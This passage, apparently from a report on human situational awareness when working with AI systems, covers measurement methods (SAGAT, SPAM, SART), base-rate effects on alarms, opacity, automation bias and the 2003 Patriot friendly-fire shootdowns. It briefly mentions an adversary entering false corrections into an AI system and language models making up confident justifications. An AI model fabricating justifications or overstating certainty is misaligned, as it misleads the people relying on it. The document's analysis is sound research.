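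Preece and Cerutti want AI systems in a coalition to have two properties. "Explainability" means that a system can account for its outputs, which gives people grounds for confidence in them. "Tellability" means that people can give a system information it lacks, which makes the whole team quicker and more effective. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers enhance AI critical to Soldier-machine teamwork* (2020), a press release about this work, describes tellability as how well the system delivers its information. That would make tellability part of explanation and leave out the flow of information from person to machine. Later in the release, Tien Pham, one of the researchers, correctly describes this flow as AI agents receiving knowledge that modifies their models.

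In the marketplace, explainability would let the expert see which movements set off the alarm, which is the lowest layer of Preece and Cerutti's layered explanations. Tellability would let her tell the system that the movements belong to a dance, so that tomorrow's performance does not set off another alarm. Her correction would be useful because machine learning usually needs many examples, and few recordings of a regional ritual may exist. But it could also suppress a real alarm if a fight broke out among the dancers, and an adversary with access to the system could enter a false correction. Preece and Cerutti warn that such mixed teams are open to exploitation in contested places.

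They also borrow a list of the strengths of machines and people from R. Jordan Crouser and Remco Chang. People contribute sociocultural awareness and broad background knowledge, as the marketplace example shows. The same example contradicts the list's claim that machines contribute "bias-free analysis". Software that learned what violence looks like from footage without any such dances is biased, and that bias causes the false alarm.

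### Knowing the label, the model or the place

Suppose the software had recognised the dance itself, which Preece and Cerutti accept is possible with enough data, and a soldier's screen read "ritual dance, no threat". The label is correct, and she accepts it without knowing why it is correct. She arguably understands the situation under the Australian wording, because her interpretation is accurate, but not under Dostal's, because she has applied neither analysis nor judgement. The difference would matter if the label were wrong, because she would have no way to notice.

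People often accept conclusions on trust. A commander who believes his liaison officer may not know her reasons either, but he can ask for them, and he knows how often she has been right. If the soldier knows how accurate the software has been in places like this one, she also has good grounds for accepting the label. But those grounds are about the software, and she still knows almost nothing about the marketplace.

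An engineer who knows the model but not the place distrusts the "violent" label immediately, because she knows that the model responds to sudden movement and that its training footage contained no dances like this one. Identifying this gap in the information is part of situational understanding, and it may stop a patrol from setting out because of the label alone. But she can't close the gap herself, because she can't learn the culture in an afternoon. The Ministry distinguishes the general awareness that people get from lectures, the competence that comes from daily contact on a long tour, and the expertise that takes immersion and usually the language. She can help most by finding someone with that expertise.

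A liaison officer who grew up near the marketplace can correct the model's label if she has the video and sound, even if she knows nothing about the model. If she gets only a text alert that reads "violence, marketplace", she has to guess, perhaps from the date of the festival. When no alert arrives, she is in the same position as the radiologist with an unflagged scan, because she can't tell whether the market is peaceful or the camera has failed.

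Her knowledge of the place can also go out of date. An officer who returns after two years away may recognise the dance but not know who now controls the square. Tripodi points out that military intervention tends to destroy the political and social order that earlier knowledge described, citing the experience of British forces in Basra between 2003 and 2005. The Ministry calls understanding "perishable".

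### How much the user must know about the AI

The liaison officer with the video and sound comes closest to understanding the situation, although she knows the least about the software. So understanding a situation does not generally require knowing how an AI model works inside. What it requires depends on how much the person can see for herself.

If the AI output is her only source, she has to evaluate its reliability and credibility, as the Ministry expects analysts to do with any source. She needs to know as much about the system as the radiologist needed to know about her triage software. If she also has the video, the software's usual confusions matter less, because she can correct a false alarm by looking. She still needs to know what the software misses and when it has failed, because nothing prompts her to look at an event it never flagged.

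Evaluation becomes harder when a system combines many sources into one result. The Ministry quotes a NATO definition of this process, called fusion, which holds that the origin of the individual items "should then no longer be apparent". In the same passage it calls the ability to corroborate sources a key element of fusion. A person who receives only the fused result cannot corroborate its sources. Suppose the marketplace alert read "violence, confirmed by audio", and the audio software had classed the chanting as hostile only because the video software had already reported a fight. The reader would think she had two independent sources when she had one. To catch the mistake, she would need to know where each item came from, but she wouldn't need to understand the mathematics of either model.

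## How awareness and understanding are measured

Someone who mistakes a fused alert for two independent sources will probably feel well informed and tell a researcher so. To uncover the mistake, the researcher has to ask a question with a known answer, such as where the audio finding came from. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 systematic reviews and counts 38 tools for measuring awareness. It sorts them into self-ratings, observer ratings, physiological measures such as eye tracking, and probes, which are questions with right and wrong answers. The best-known probes are SAGAT and SPAM, and the best-known self-rating is SART.

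### SAGAT: freezing the task

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) needs a simulation that researchers can stop. For the analyst at the base, it would work as follows:

1. The researchers break her job down into goals, decisions and the information that each decision requires.
2. They turn this information into questions.
3. She works in the simulation until they freeze it, at a moment she cannot predict, and blank her screens.
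4. She answers from memory. Where is the truck? Which site does its track lead to? When will it reach the barrier?
5. They restart the simulation and later compare her answers with its true state, or with the answers of experts who had full information.

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, questions used to measure an operator's awareness should be clear, relevant to that awareness and easy to mark right or wrong. The question "Is the truck suspicious?" would not meet these criteria.

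In this example with invented numbers, 20 analysts use the base's current screen (A) and another 20 use a new screen (B) with a larger map and clearer figures. Each analyst answers ten questions at each level.

| Level | Sample question | Screen A, average correct | Screen B, average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | How fast is the truck moving? | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 2, comprehension | Which site does its route put at risk? | 5.5 | 6.0 |
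| 3, projection | When will it reach the barrier? | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Analysts scored a total of 16 out of 30 with screen A and 19 with screen B, and nearly all of the gain was in perception. A researcher who reported only totals would miss this and conclude simply that B improves awareness. Analysts with screen B read the figures better but forecast no better, so the designer might next have the screen calculate the arrival time.

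With 20 people in each group, if scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1.5²/20 + 1.5²/20), or about 0.47. The gain of 2.5 at level 1 is more than five times that, while the gain of 0.5 at level 2 could easily be due to chance. At level 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +1. Any difference between the screens for projection is therefore probably no larger than one question in ten, but the experiment has not shown that they are equal.

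SAGAT measures what a person has in mind when the screens go blank, so it can underrate the awareness of someone who deliberately leaves a fact on the display because she can find it quickly. The results also depend heavily on which questions are asked. Moens and colleagues point out that choosing the questions takes expert judgement, even though marking the answers is objective.

### SPAM: asking while the work goes on

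In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the displays stay visible. A researcher, perhaps playing a colleague on the telephone, tells the analyst that a question is waiting, which she can put off until she has time. The researcher then asks, for example, whether the truck or the patrol is closer to the barrier, and records her answer and how long she took to give it.

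A fast, correct answer means she either knew the fact or knew where to find it. This fits Sarter and Woods's view that awareness includes information a person can retrieve quickly. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because she may have lost track of the truck, the display may be cluttered, or she may have been busy.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two techniques using 243 studies and reports a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. Sensitivity here is the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that the researchers had expected between conditions, such as two displays. This assumes that the expected differences were real. The 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with freezes, adequate samples and separate analysis by level or question. Across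 all 152 SAGAT studies, sensitivity was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's.

Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM equally predictive of performance, although Moens and colleagues describe SAGAT as the better predictor. She also found that SPAM interfered with people's performance or workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of the 11 studies that tested for it. Letting people postpone questions is also a problem because they tend to answer in quiet moments, when their awareness may be at its best.

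It is still unclear whether a freeze changes awareness itself. A question about the fuel store may remind the analyst that it matters, and she may watch it more closely when the simulation restarts. Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as best practice, but they note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from reviews by its inventor. Those reviews do cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. SPAM is more practical where nobody can stop the work.

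### SART: asking people to rate themselves

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people finish a task and then rate their awareness of it on numerical scales. The method is cheap, does not interrupt the task and works outside a simulator. Researchers can use the same scales in a cockpit or a hospital, whereas the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) needs new questions for each job.

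People are poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies, reported in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), found a very poor correlation between self-rated and objectively measured awareness. She attributes this partly to people getting little feedback and not knowing what information they are missing. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and a good result can lead people to rate their awareness too highly. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people answered factual questions and said how confident they were. Higher SART scores were associated with more confidence but less accuracy.

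Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), in which 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on it too much and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. These figures seem contradictory, but the 46% and the 45% add up to less than 100%, so they could be entirely different drivers, and all four figures are self-reports. Endsley also suggests that an autopilot may make awareness more variable, because a driver has more time to look around but may also drift off. A single rating after the journey would not show this variation, and drivers who do not notice their lapses will not know when to pay more attention.

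Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside factual questions because they help separate analysts who are wrong but unsure from those who are wrong and confident. An unsure analyst will probably check her answer, so a researcher should worry more about the confident one.

Other methods do not rely on self-assessment, but they have their own limits. Eye tracking mostly measures level 1 because it shows only where someone looked, and a trainee radiologist can stare at a bright crescent without recognising it as blood. Expert observers can rate a team's behaviour, as they often do in healthcare, but they tend to agree less about awareness than about other skills.

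### How well awareness predicts performance

The 47 studies in which Endsley found that awareness predicted performance are weaker evidence than they seem. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) report in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and statistically significant, regardless of how many others were not.

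Requiring only one significant correlation makes success likely even when the relationship is modest. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test would be significant about 41% of the time. The median paper reported three correlations for each measure of awareness. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. With ten tests it is over 99%.

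Endsley also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which gives a mean of about 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 usable correlations from 38 of the papers, the mean fell to 0.29. Endsley justified the selection by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, since knowing a truck's colour should not help anyone predict its arrival. But researchers need to decide what is relevant before they see which correlations are significant.

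In a larger meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) found a mean correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. The mean correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive relationship. On average, people with better awareness perform better, but the relationship is too weak for designers to assume that a screen that raises SAGAT scores will also improve decisions, so they have to measure both.

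### Testing what a user knows about the AI

Researchers can ask SAGAT questions about an AI system as well as about the road. They can base several on the National Academies' list of things to know about an AI system, such as whether the radar feed is reaching the system, how old the data behind a label are, and what the system will do next. These questions test the analyst's awareness of the system at that moment.

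A user's mental model of the system needs a different test. Endsley notes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that users have to build this model from experience and often get it wrong.

The simplest test is to show the user a new case and ask her to predict the output before she sees it. If most cases are easy, however, she can score well without knowing the software's weaknesses. In the Geneva test, the software left about 82% of the 2,153 head scans unflagged, so a radiologist who predicted "no flag" every time would have been right about 82% of the time. A radiologist who could spot every bleed herself, and believed that the software could too, would have been right about 93% of the time, because the software was wrong on only 154 scans.

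A better test includes many cases that the system gets wrong and asks the user to identify them. Suppose the software is wrong on ten of twenty scans. One radiologist expects errors on nine of the ten scans it gets wrong, but also on eight of the ten it gets right. Her colleague expects errors on seven of the wrong ones and one of the right ones. The first radiologist identifies more errors, but only because she distrusts almost every result. Her colleague has the better mental model because she is better at distinguishing the software's errors from its correct results.

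What-if questions test whether the user knows what the output depends on. Suppose the analyst believes that the system labels vehicles as threats when they leave the main road, but it actually responds to their slowing down. Vehicles usually slow down when they turn off, so she will predict most labels correctly for the wrong reason. The researcher can ask her what the label would be if the truck took the same track without slowing down, then run the system on that case to check her answer.

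Testing whether a user can predict the output for an altered case is harder with language models because the same prompt can produce different answers. The researcher should run the altered case several times and ask the user how often a given kind of answer will appear. She also has to repeat the test after the model is updated.

### Why trust, satisfaction and agreement are not enough

Asking people whether they trust an AI system and counting how often they accept its outputs do not show what they know about the situation, although both are much easier than writing questions with known answers.

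Trust is an attitude towards the system. The analyst may trust it because she has learned where it works well, or because she has never seen it fail. In the National Academies' account, trust affects awareness by changing where people direct their attention. An analyst who trusts the system a lot may stop checking the camera, so her trust score could rise as her awareness falls. Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, since a clean screen that hides the age of the radar data may be more pleasant to use than one that shows it.

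Agreement with the system is also an ambiguous measure of awareness. If the system is right 90% of the time, an analyst who accepts every label without looking at the road will also be right 90% of the time, so her score doesn't measure her own awareness. Researchers should at least count separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, because accepting wrong ones is overreliance. These counts still measure behaviour rather than awareness. An analyst might reject a wrong threat label because she saw a water company's logo on the truck, or because she was tired of calling out the patrol. To find out which, the researcher has to ask her what she knew when she decided.

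### Measuring awareness in slow work

SAGAT can work outside fast simulations. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on command staff's computers at two set times each day, and the exercise resumed after they answered. The researchers needed to know the planned events in advance to write specific questions.

Someone who reviews an AI-drafted report or a change to a program works differently from either a pilot or a command staff. The text does not move while she reads it, and she is free to reread it. Blanking her screen would mostly test her memory of the wording. The researcher needs to ask about what lies behind the text and what will follow from approving it, for example:

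| | AI-drafted report | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which documents did the system open? | Which files did it change? |
| Comprehension | Which conclusion depends on a single source? | What does the program now do differently? |
| Projection | Which conclusion would change if the latest sales figures proved wrong? | What will happen when a customer leaves the form blank? |
| Gaps | Which relevant document did the system never open? | Which cases has nobody tested? |

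To know the correct answers, the researcher can withhold a document from the system, plant a fault in the code and log what the system opened. The reviewer should have the text in front of her, as in SPAM, but in an afternoon's work, whether she can find the evidence matters more than a few seconds' delay in answering.

The questions about gaps begin to test situational understanding, which is harder to score. In the truck example, a researcher could ask why the driver might have left the main road, what missing fact would settle the question, and who could supply it. Experts would need to list acceptable answers in advance, and two people should score the replies independently, judging each one on the evidence the analyst had.

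In slow work, a researcher's questions can change the awareness they are meant to measure, because the reviewer has time to act on them. If a researcher asks halfway through whether the system read the annex, the reviewer will probably check, and her awareness will improve because of the test. In simulations, Endsley found SAGAT less sensitive when researchers asked their questions only after the trial. But the aim here is to measure what the reviewer is aware of when she approves the work, so the researcher should ask immediately after she approves it.

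## What an opaque AI output hides from its user

An analyst who sees only the word "threat" beside a truck cannot answer many questions about the AI system, however attentive she is, because her screen doesn't show the information she needs. The missing information differs at each level of situational awareness.

At level 1, she sees the result but not the inputs. The system may have combined the radar, the camera and the gate's delivery schedule, or it may have used the radar alone because fog had blocked the camera and the connection to the gate was down. She could easily mistake a missing input for a negative finding, because the system can give the same label when no delivery is scheduled and when it could not reach the gate to check. A one-word label omits all the cues that, according to Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, people normally use to decide how much confidence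 to place in information: its source, the conditions that produced it, its age, any data that conflict with it, and how noisy or ambiguous it is.

At level 2, she can't tell what the result means at this base tonight. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, explains that a machine learning system used in military decisions might identify a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. The "threat" label is likewise a measure of resemblance. Whether that resemblance means this truck is dangerous depends on what the training data contained and how common threats are on this road.

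At level 3, the analyst can't tell what would change the label or when the system will fail. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns military commanders that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape is different. The analyst has no way to know how far her road differs from the roads in the training footage.

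The problem grows when a system merges several steps into one output. Suppose it detects the truck, classifies it, infers the driver's intent, predicts his route and recommends a response. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An analyst who saw the steps separately could reject the inferred intent and keep the predicted route. If she sees only the recommendation, as Holland Michel points out, she can only decide whether to rely on the system.

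### What an alarm means where threats are rare

Suppose the system catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless vehicles. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many of the vehicles are threats, so it may not be close to 95%.

If 1% of 10,000 vehicles are threats, the system flags 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right. In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are threats, the share of alarms that are right is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

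| Vehicles that are threats | Correct alarms per 10,000 vehicles | False alarms per 10,000 vehicles | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

An alarm from this system multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a threat by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), whatever the odds were beforehand. The alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one vehicle in 20 is a threat. It looks the same in every row of the table, so the analyst has to learn from another source which row applies.

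The same thing happens with real software. In the Geneva test, where about 15% of the head scans showed a bleed, about 73% of the software's flags were right. If only 1% of a clinic's patients had a bleed and the software's error rates stayed the same, about 13% of its flags would be right. A radiologist who moved from the hospital to the clinic and kept her old expectations would trust the flags far too much.

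A confidence figure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the screen labels a truck "threat, 87%", and the figure was accurate on test data in which half the vehicles were threats. On a road where 1% of vehicles are threats, a truck that looks and behaves the same way has only about a 6% chance of being a threat.

The system is still useful even though only 16% of its alarms are correct. When 1% of vehicles are threats, only five of the 9,410 vehicles it leaves unflagged are threats. An alarm is a good reason to point a camera at the truck but a poor reason to shoot at it. If a second, equally accurate detector also gave an alarm, the chance of a threat would rise from 16% to about 78%, provided the two detectors made their errors independently. Two detectors trained on the same data may well make the same mistake.

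### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the workings to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, where the user lacks the training to understand them. The third arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful.

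The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. If the vendor of the threat detector won't disclose what its training footage contained, the base can demand the information in its contract. If the vendor supplies a technical report that the analyst can't read, she needs training or a colleague who can read it. Neither remedy helps much when the opacity comes from the system's scale, because even a specialist with full access to a large neural network can't tell from its millions of numerical settings why it classified the truck as a threat. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* notes that developers often don't know which features of a situation their own system uses.

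In practice, several forms of opacity occur together. Probasco and colleagues surveyed AI systems offered to armed forces. They say they lack exact information about how each system works, and that commanders may lack it too. They add that the field moves so fast that a detailed analysis would soon be out of date.

The frequent updates that Endsley warns about also make an AI system opaque. An analyst may learn from experience that the system confuses water tankers with fuel tankers, and allow for it. If an update fixes that fault but makes the system confuse fire engines with fuel tankers, her mental model will be out of date without her knowing, and she will doubt labels that are now right and accept ones that are wrong. A plain notice of what had changed would help her more than publishing the code.

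### Endsley's five ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a job to reduce the human's role, but the work that remains is often harder and more crucial, and the operator gets less practice at it. Endsley argues that AI has these problems too, along with five of its own.

| Irony | Endsley's argument in 2023 | How well it holds in late 2026 |
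|---|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent | It copes badly with new situations and lacks a model of causes | Later systems have overtaken much of her account of their ability |
| More intelligent and adaptive AI is harder to understand | It has no readable rules, and it changes | Holds, though many systems change through updates and not during use |
| More capable AI weakens people's ability to compensate for its faults | People lose awareness and don't notice that they have lost it | Holds where the user mainly monitors |
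| More intelligent AI has more obscure limits and biases | Neither developers nor users can see them, and they influence the user's own judgement | Holds, though testing can reveal some of them |
| More natural communication makes reliability harder to judge | Fluent text removes the cues people use | Holds, though links to sources restore some cues |

The first irony is the most outdated. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information in its underlying database and predict likely words, and she cited its maker's website as saying that it had no reasoning or creativity. Leading models now solve research problems in mathematics and complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. She also cited a test from January 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 misinformation topics, but that result can't be used to estimate a current model's error rate. Her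 warning about unfamiliar situations is less outdated, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and still mistake a lost driver for an attacker.

The other four ironies don't depend on AI being weak. They are supposed to get worse as it improves, which makes sense because people who rarely see a fault have little chance to learn what one looks like. But better AI doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. Suppose a system makes ten errors in every hundred cases and its user catches eight of them. If a better system makes two errors and she catches neither, two errors get through with either system. The irony is real, because her checking has become worthless, but the overall result is the same. If the better system made only one error, the result would improve. It therefore takes measurement to tell whether the ironies outweigh the gains in accuracy.

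### Anchoring and fluent language

According to Endsley, people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation. They start from it and then look for information to support or reject it, and seldom judge the case first and then compare their view with the AI's. This makes confirmation bias more likely, as when an analyst who has already read "threat" takes a slowing truck for a probe of the fence.

Anchoring matters because a human check is most valuable when the person's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the system is wrong in ten cases out of a hundred, and an analyst judging alone would get two of those ten wrong. If seeing the system's label first makes her get five of them wrong, her check leaves five errors instead of two. The ICRC adds that people are especially likely to rely too much on an output that fits what they already expected.

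*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan. One group received correct ChatGPT advice on written cases, and another received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The second group diagnosed less accurately, although all the doctors had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice. Some of the difference may have arisen because the second group received less correct advice, rather than because it followed the errors. A third group with no advice would have helped to separate these two effects.

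Fluent language can also hide the difference between a measurement and a guess. Suppose a language model writes: "A truck has left the main road and is approaching the fuel store at 40 kilometres an hour, consistent with hostile reconnaissance." The speed is a radar measurement and the last phrase is a guess about the driver's intent, but both are worded with the same confidence. A crude display that showed the speed in one box and "intent: unknown" in another would be less pleasant to read but more informative.

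*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the accuracy of the answers better. The harm therefore came from wording that sounded equally sure of strong and weak answers, rather than from fluency itself, since the revised explanations were fluent too.

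CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can also make up justifications, which may make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Probasco and colleagues worry that users may treat a conversational system as a human companion if it offers to identify enemy units, search the literature and draft plans, and may then ask it to do things that nobody has tested. A soldier who gets a good answer about a tank may reasonably, but wrongly, expect an equally good one about a tribal dispute.

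### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers classify the objects that its radar tracks and show operators the results as icons on a screen. The computers used programmed criteria rather than a neural network, but the crews still had to act on a category without seeing how well it fitted the object.

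The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded signals automatically, and received no reply. The track met all the computer's criteria. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

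The symbol left gaps at all three levels:

- At level 1, the crew knew that no reply had come but not why. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning, so its own crew didn't know either. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- At level 2, the symbol meant less than it seemed to. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were "very broad". The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
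- At level 3, the classification was about to become doubtful. If the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed for situational awareness had atrophied. The crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that the inquiry thought would have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

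On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary of the investigation did not explain the misidentification. The second battery's agreement added little evidence that the aircraft was a missile, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

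The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the shootdowns with the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. In 30 days there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A hypothetical system that caught all nine missiles but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would give 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its alarms would be right. Patriot did far better, since crews engaged all nine missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft. But with so many friendly flights for each missile, a classifier has to be very accurate before anyone can safely fire based on its output alone.

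The Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. It recommended more operator oversight and control. In a heavy attack, most alarms would be right and a minute's delay might kill the crew, so trusting the symbol could be the better policy. The crews needed a way to recognise which of the two situations they were in.

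Opacity was only one of the causes. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, and a better symbol would not have changed some of them, such as the aircraft's route and misleading instructions to aircrew. The mistake was also not unique to Patriot. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recounts how the US Navy more recently shot down one of its own jets after identifying it as an anti-ship missile.

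### When accuracy can replace explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a well-tested opaque system can be a better choice in medicine than a less accurate one whose reasoning people can follow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. They have also adopted treatments that had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, measuring patients' outcomes protects them better than having a plausible account of the mechanism.

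This argument is strong when three conditions hold: the test cases resemble the cases at hand, the true answers eventually become known, and the system stays the same between the test and its use. Software that looks for bleeding on head scans can meet all three. A hospital can test the software on its own patients, compare the results with expert readings, and repeat the test after an update.

Threat detection rarely meets these conditions. Real attacks are few, attackers change their methods to avoid detection, and if the patrol turns a driver back, nobody may learn what he intended. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A model can use physics to predict where a ballistic missile will land, but not where an enemy commander will send his troops.

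London's argument also defends only limited opacity. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works still knows the dose, which patients it suits and what its side effects are. The equivalent for an AI output is knowing which inputs the system received, where it has been accurate and what it tends to confuse. Proven accuracy can make up for missing reasons, but the radiologist can't learn from it whether the software received this patient's scan, and the analyst can't learn from it how common threats are on her road.

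Human experts are opaque too, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a machine. An experienced radiologist may recognise a bleed at a glance and be unable to say exactly how, and people accept her judgement. Comparing her with an AI system is fair when both have a record of performance on similar cases. But a colleague can ask the radiologist whether she has seen the earlier scan, and she usually knows when a case is outside her specialty. Many AI outputs allow neither check. Copies of one system also repeat the same error at every site, whereas a second radiologist may catch what the first one missed.

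Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly benefit the engineers who design and repair a system, while soldiers need to predict what it will do in a given situation. When a weapon operates without human oversight, explanations are useless during the mission because nobody is there to read them. A person overseeing the weapon may not have time to read a full explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters. Wood also fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system.

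Wood prefers the model of a dog and its handler. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food. A stranger with a written guide to the six kinds would do badly, because the guide might describe a sniff as "faster" and the stranger wouldn't know what it was faster than. An animal psychologist could explain dogs in general and still predict Buddy less well than Wood can. Wood wants soldiers to get to know a particular AI system in a similar way, by training alongside it.

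Much of Wood's argument is convincing, and it conflicts less with the case for awareness than its target suggests. One purpose of a good mental model is to predict a system's behaviour, and Wood is arguing about the best way to acquire such a model. He applies the same reasoning to the USS Vincennes, whose crew he thinks failed because of poor teamwork and overconfidence in the system, not because the system was inexplicable. The missing communications in the Tornado case also fit his view.

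Familiarity works best when a handler stays with one system, the system changes little, and its faults are frequent enough for her to see them in training. It works badly for rare faults. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but they had learned to trust the system in exercises that seldom showed them a friendly aircraft marked with a missile's symbol. A handler with years of experience would have been no better prepared if she had never seen that mistake. Someone has to stage rare faults in training or show the operator, when she decides, that the system's classification depends on a missing reply.

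## Displays that show what the AI system is doing

If the Patriot crew's screen had shown how broad the criteria for the missile symbol were, the crew might have used that information in the minute before they fired. A full account of how the computer had classified the Tornado could have helped only later crews if it was produced the next day.

The National Academies make a similar distinction between display transparency and explanation. Their committee thinks that when time is short, people will base their decisions mainly on the live display. Explanations will mostly improve their mental models, and so their awareness on later occasions. When people have time to read, both can affect the current decision.

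Endsley adds that display transparency belongs on the screen the operator is already using, while explanations are often separate from it. Her example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor. The warning "AOA disagree" tells pilots that the readings from the two AOA sensors do not match. Pilots whose aircraft is diving need that warning immediately, and a description of the software's logic would not help them.

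The boundary between transparency and explanation is unclear when a screen gives a reason with its recommendation. "Take the valley road: fog ahead" explains the recommendation, but it arrives while the user can still act on it. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) separates the terms by function rather than timing, with transparency disclosing information and explanation clarifying it. Timing matters more to someone who has to decide, and most experiments on displays include reasons that arrive in time to act on.

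### One screen at three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, presents the best-known plan for such displays. Its SAT model adapts Endsley's three levels to describe what an agent, which can be a robot or planning software, should show its operator. Level 1 shows the agent's goals, status and plans, level 2 its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 its predictions and their uncertainty.

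Suppose a dispatcher has to get a fuel tanker to the analyst's base before the gate closes at 19:00. A route-planning assistant recommends a change of route, and each level adds something to her screen:

| Level | What the screen adds | What the dispatcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goals, status and plans | Goal: arrive by 19:00. Tanker at kilometre 18, moving at 50 km/h. Proposed change: take the valley road at junction 4. | Whether the assistant has the right goal and the right tanker |
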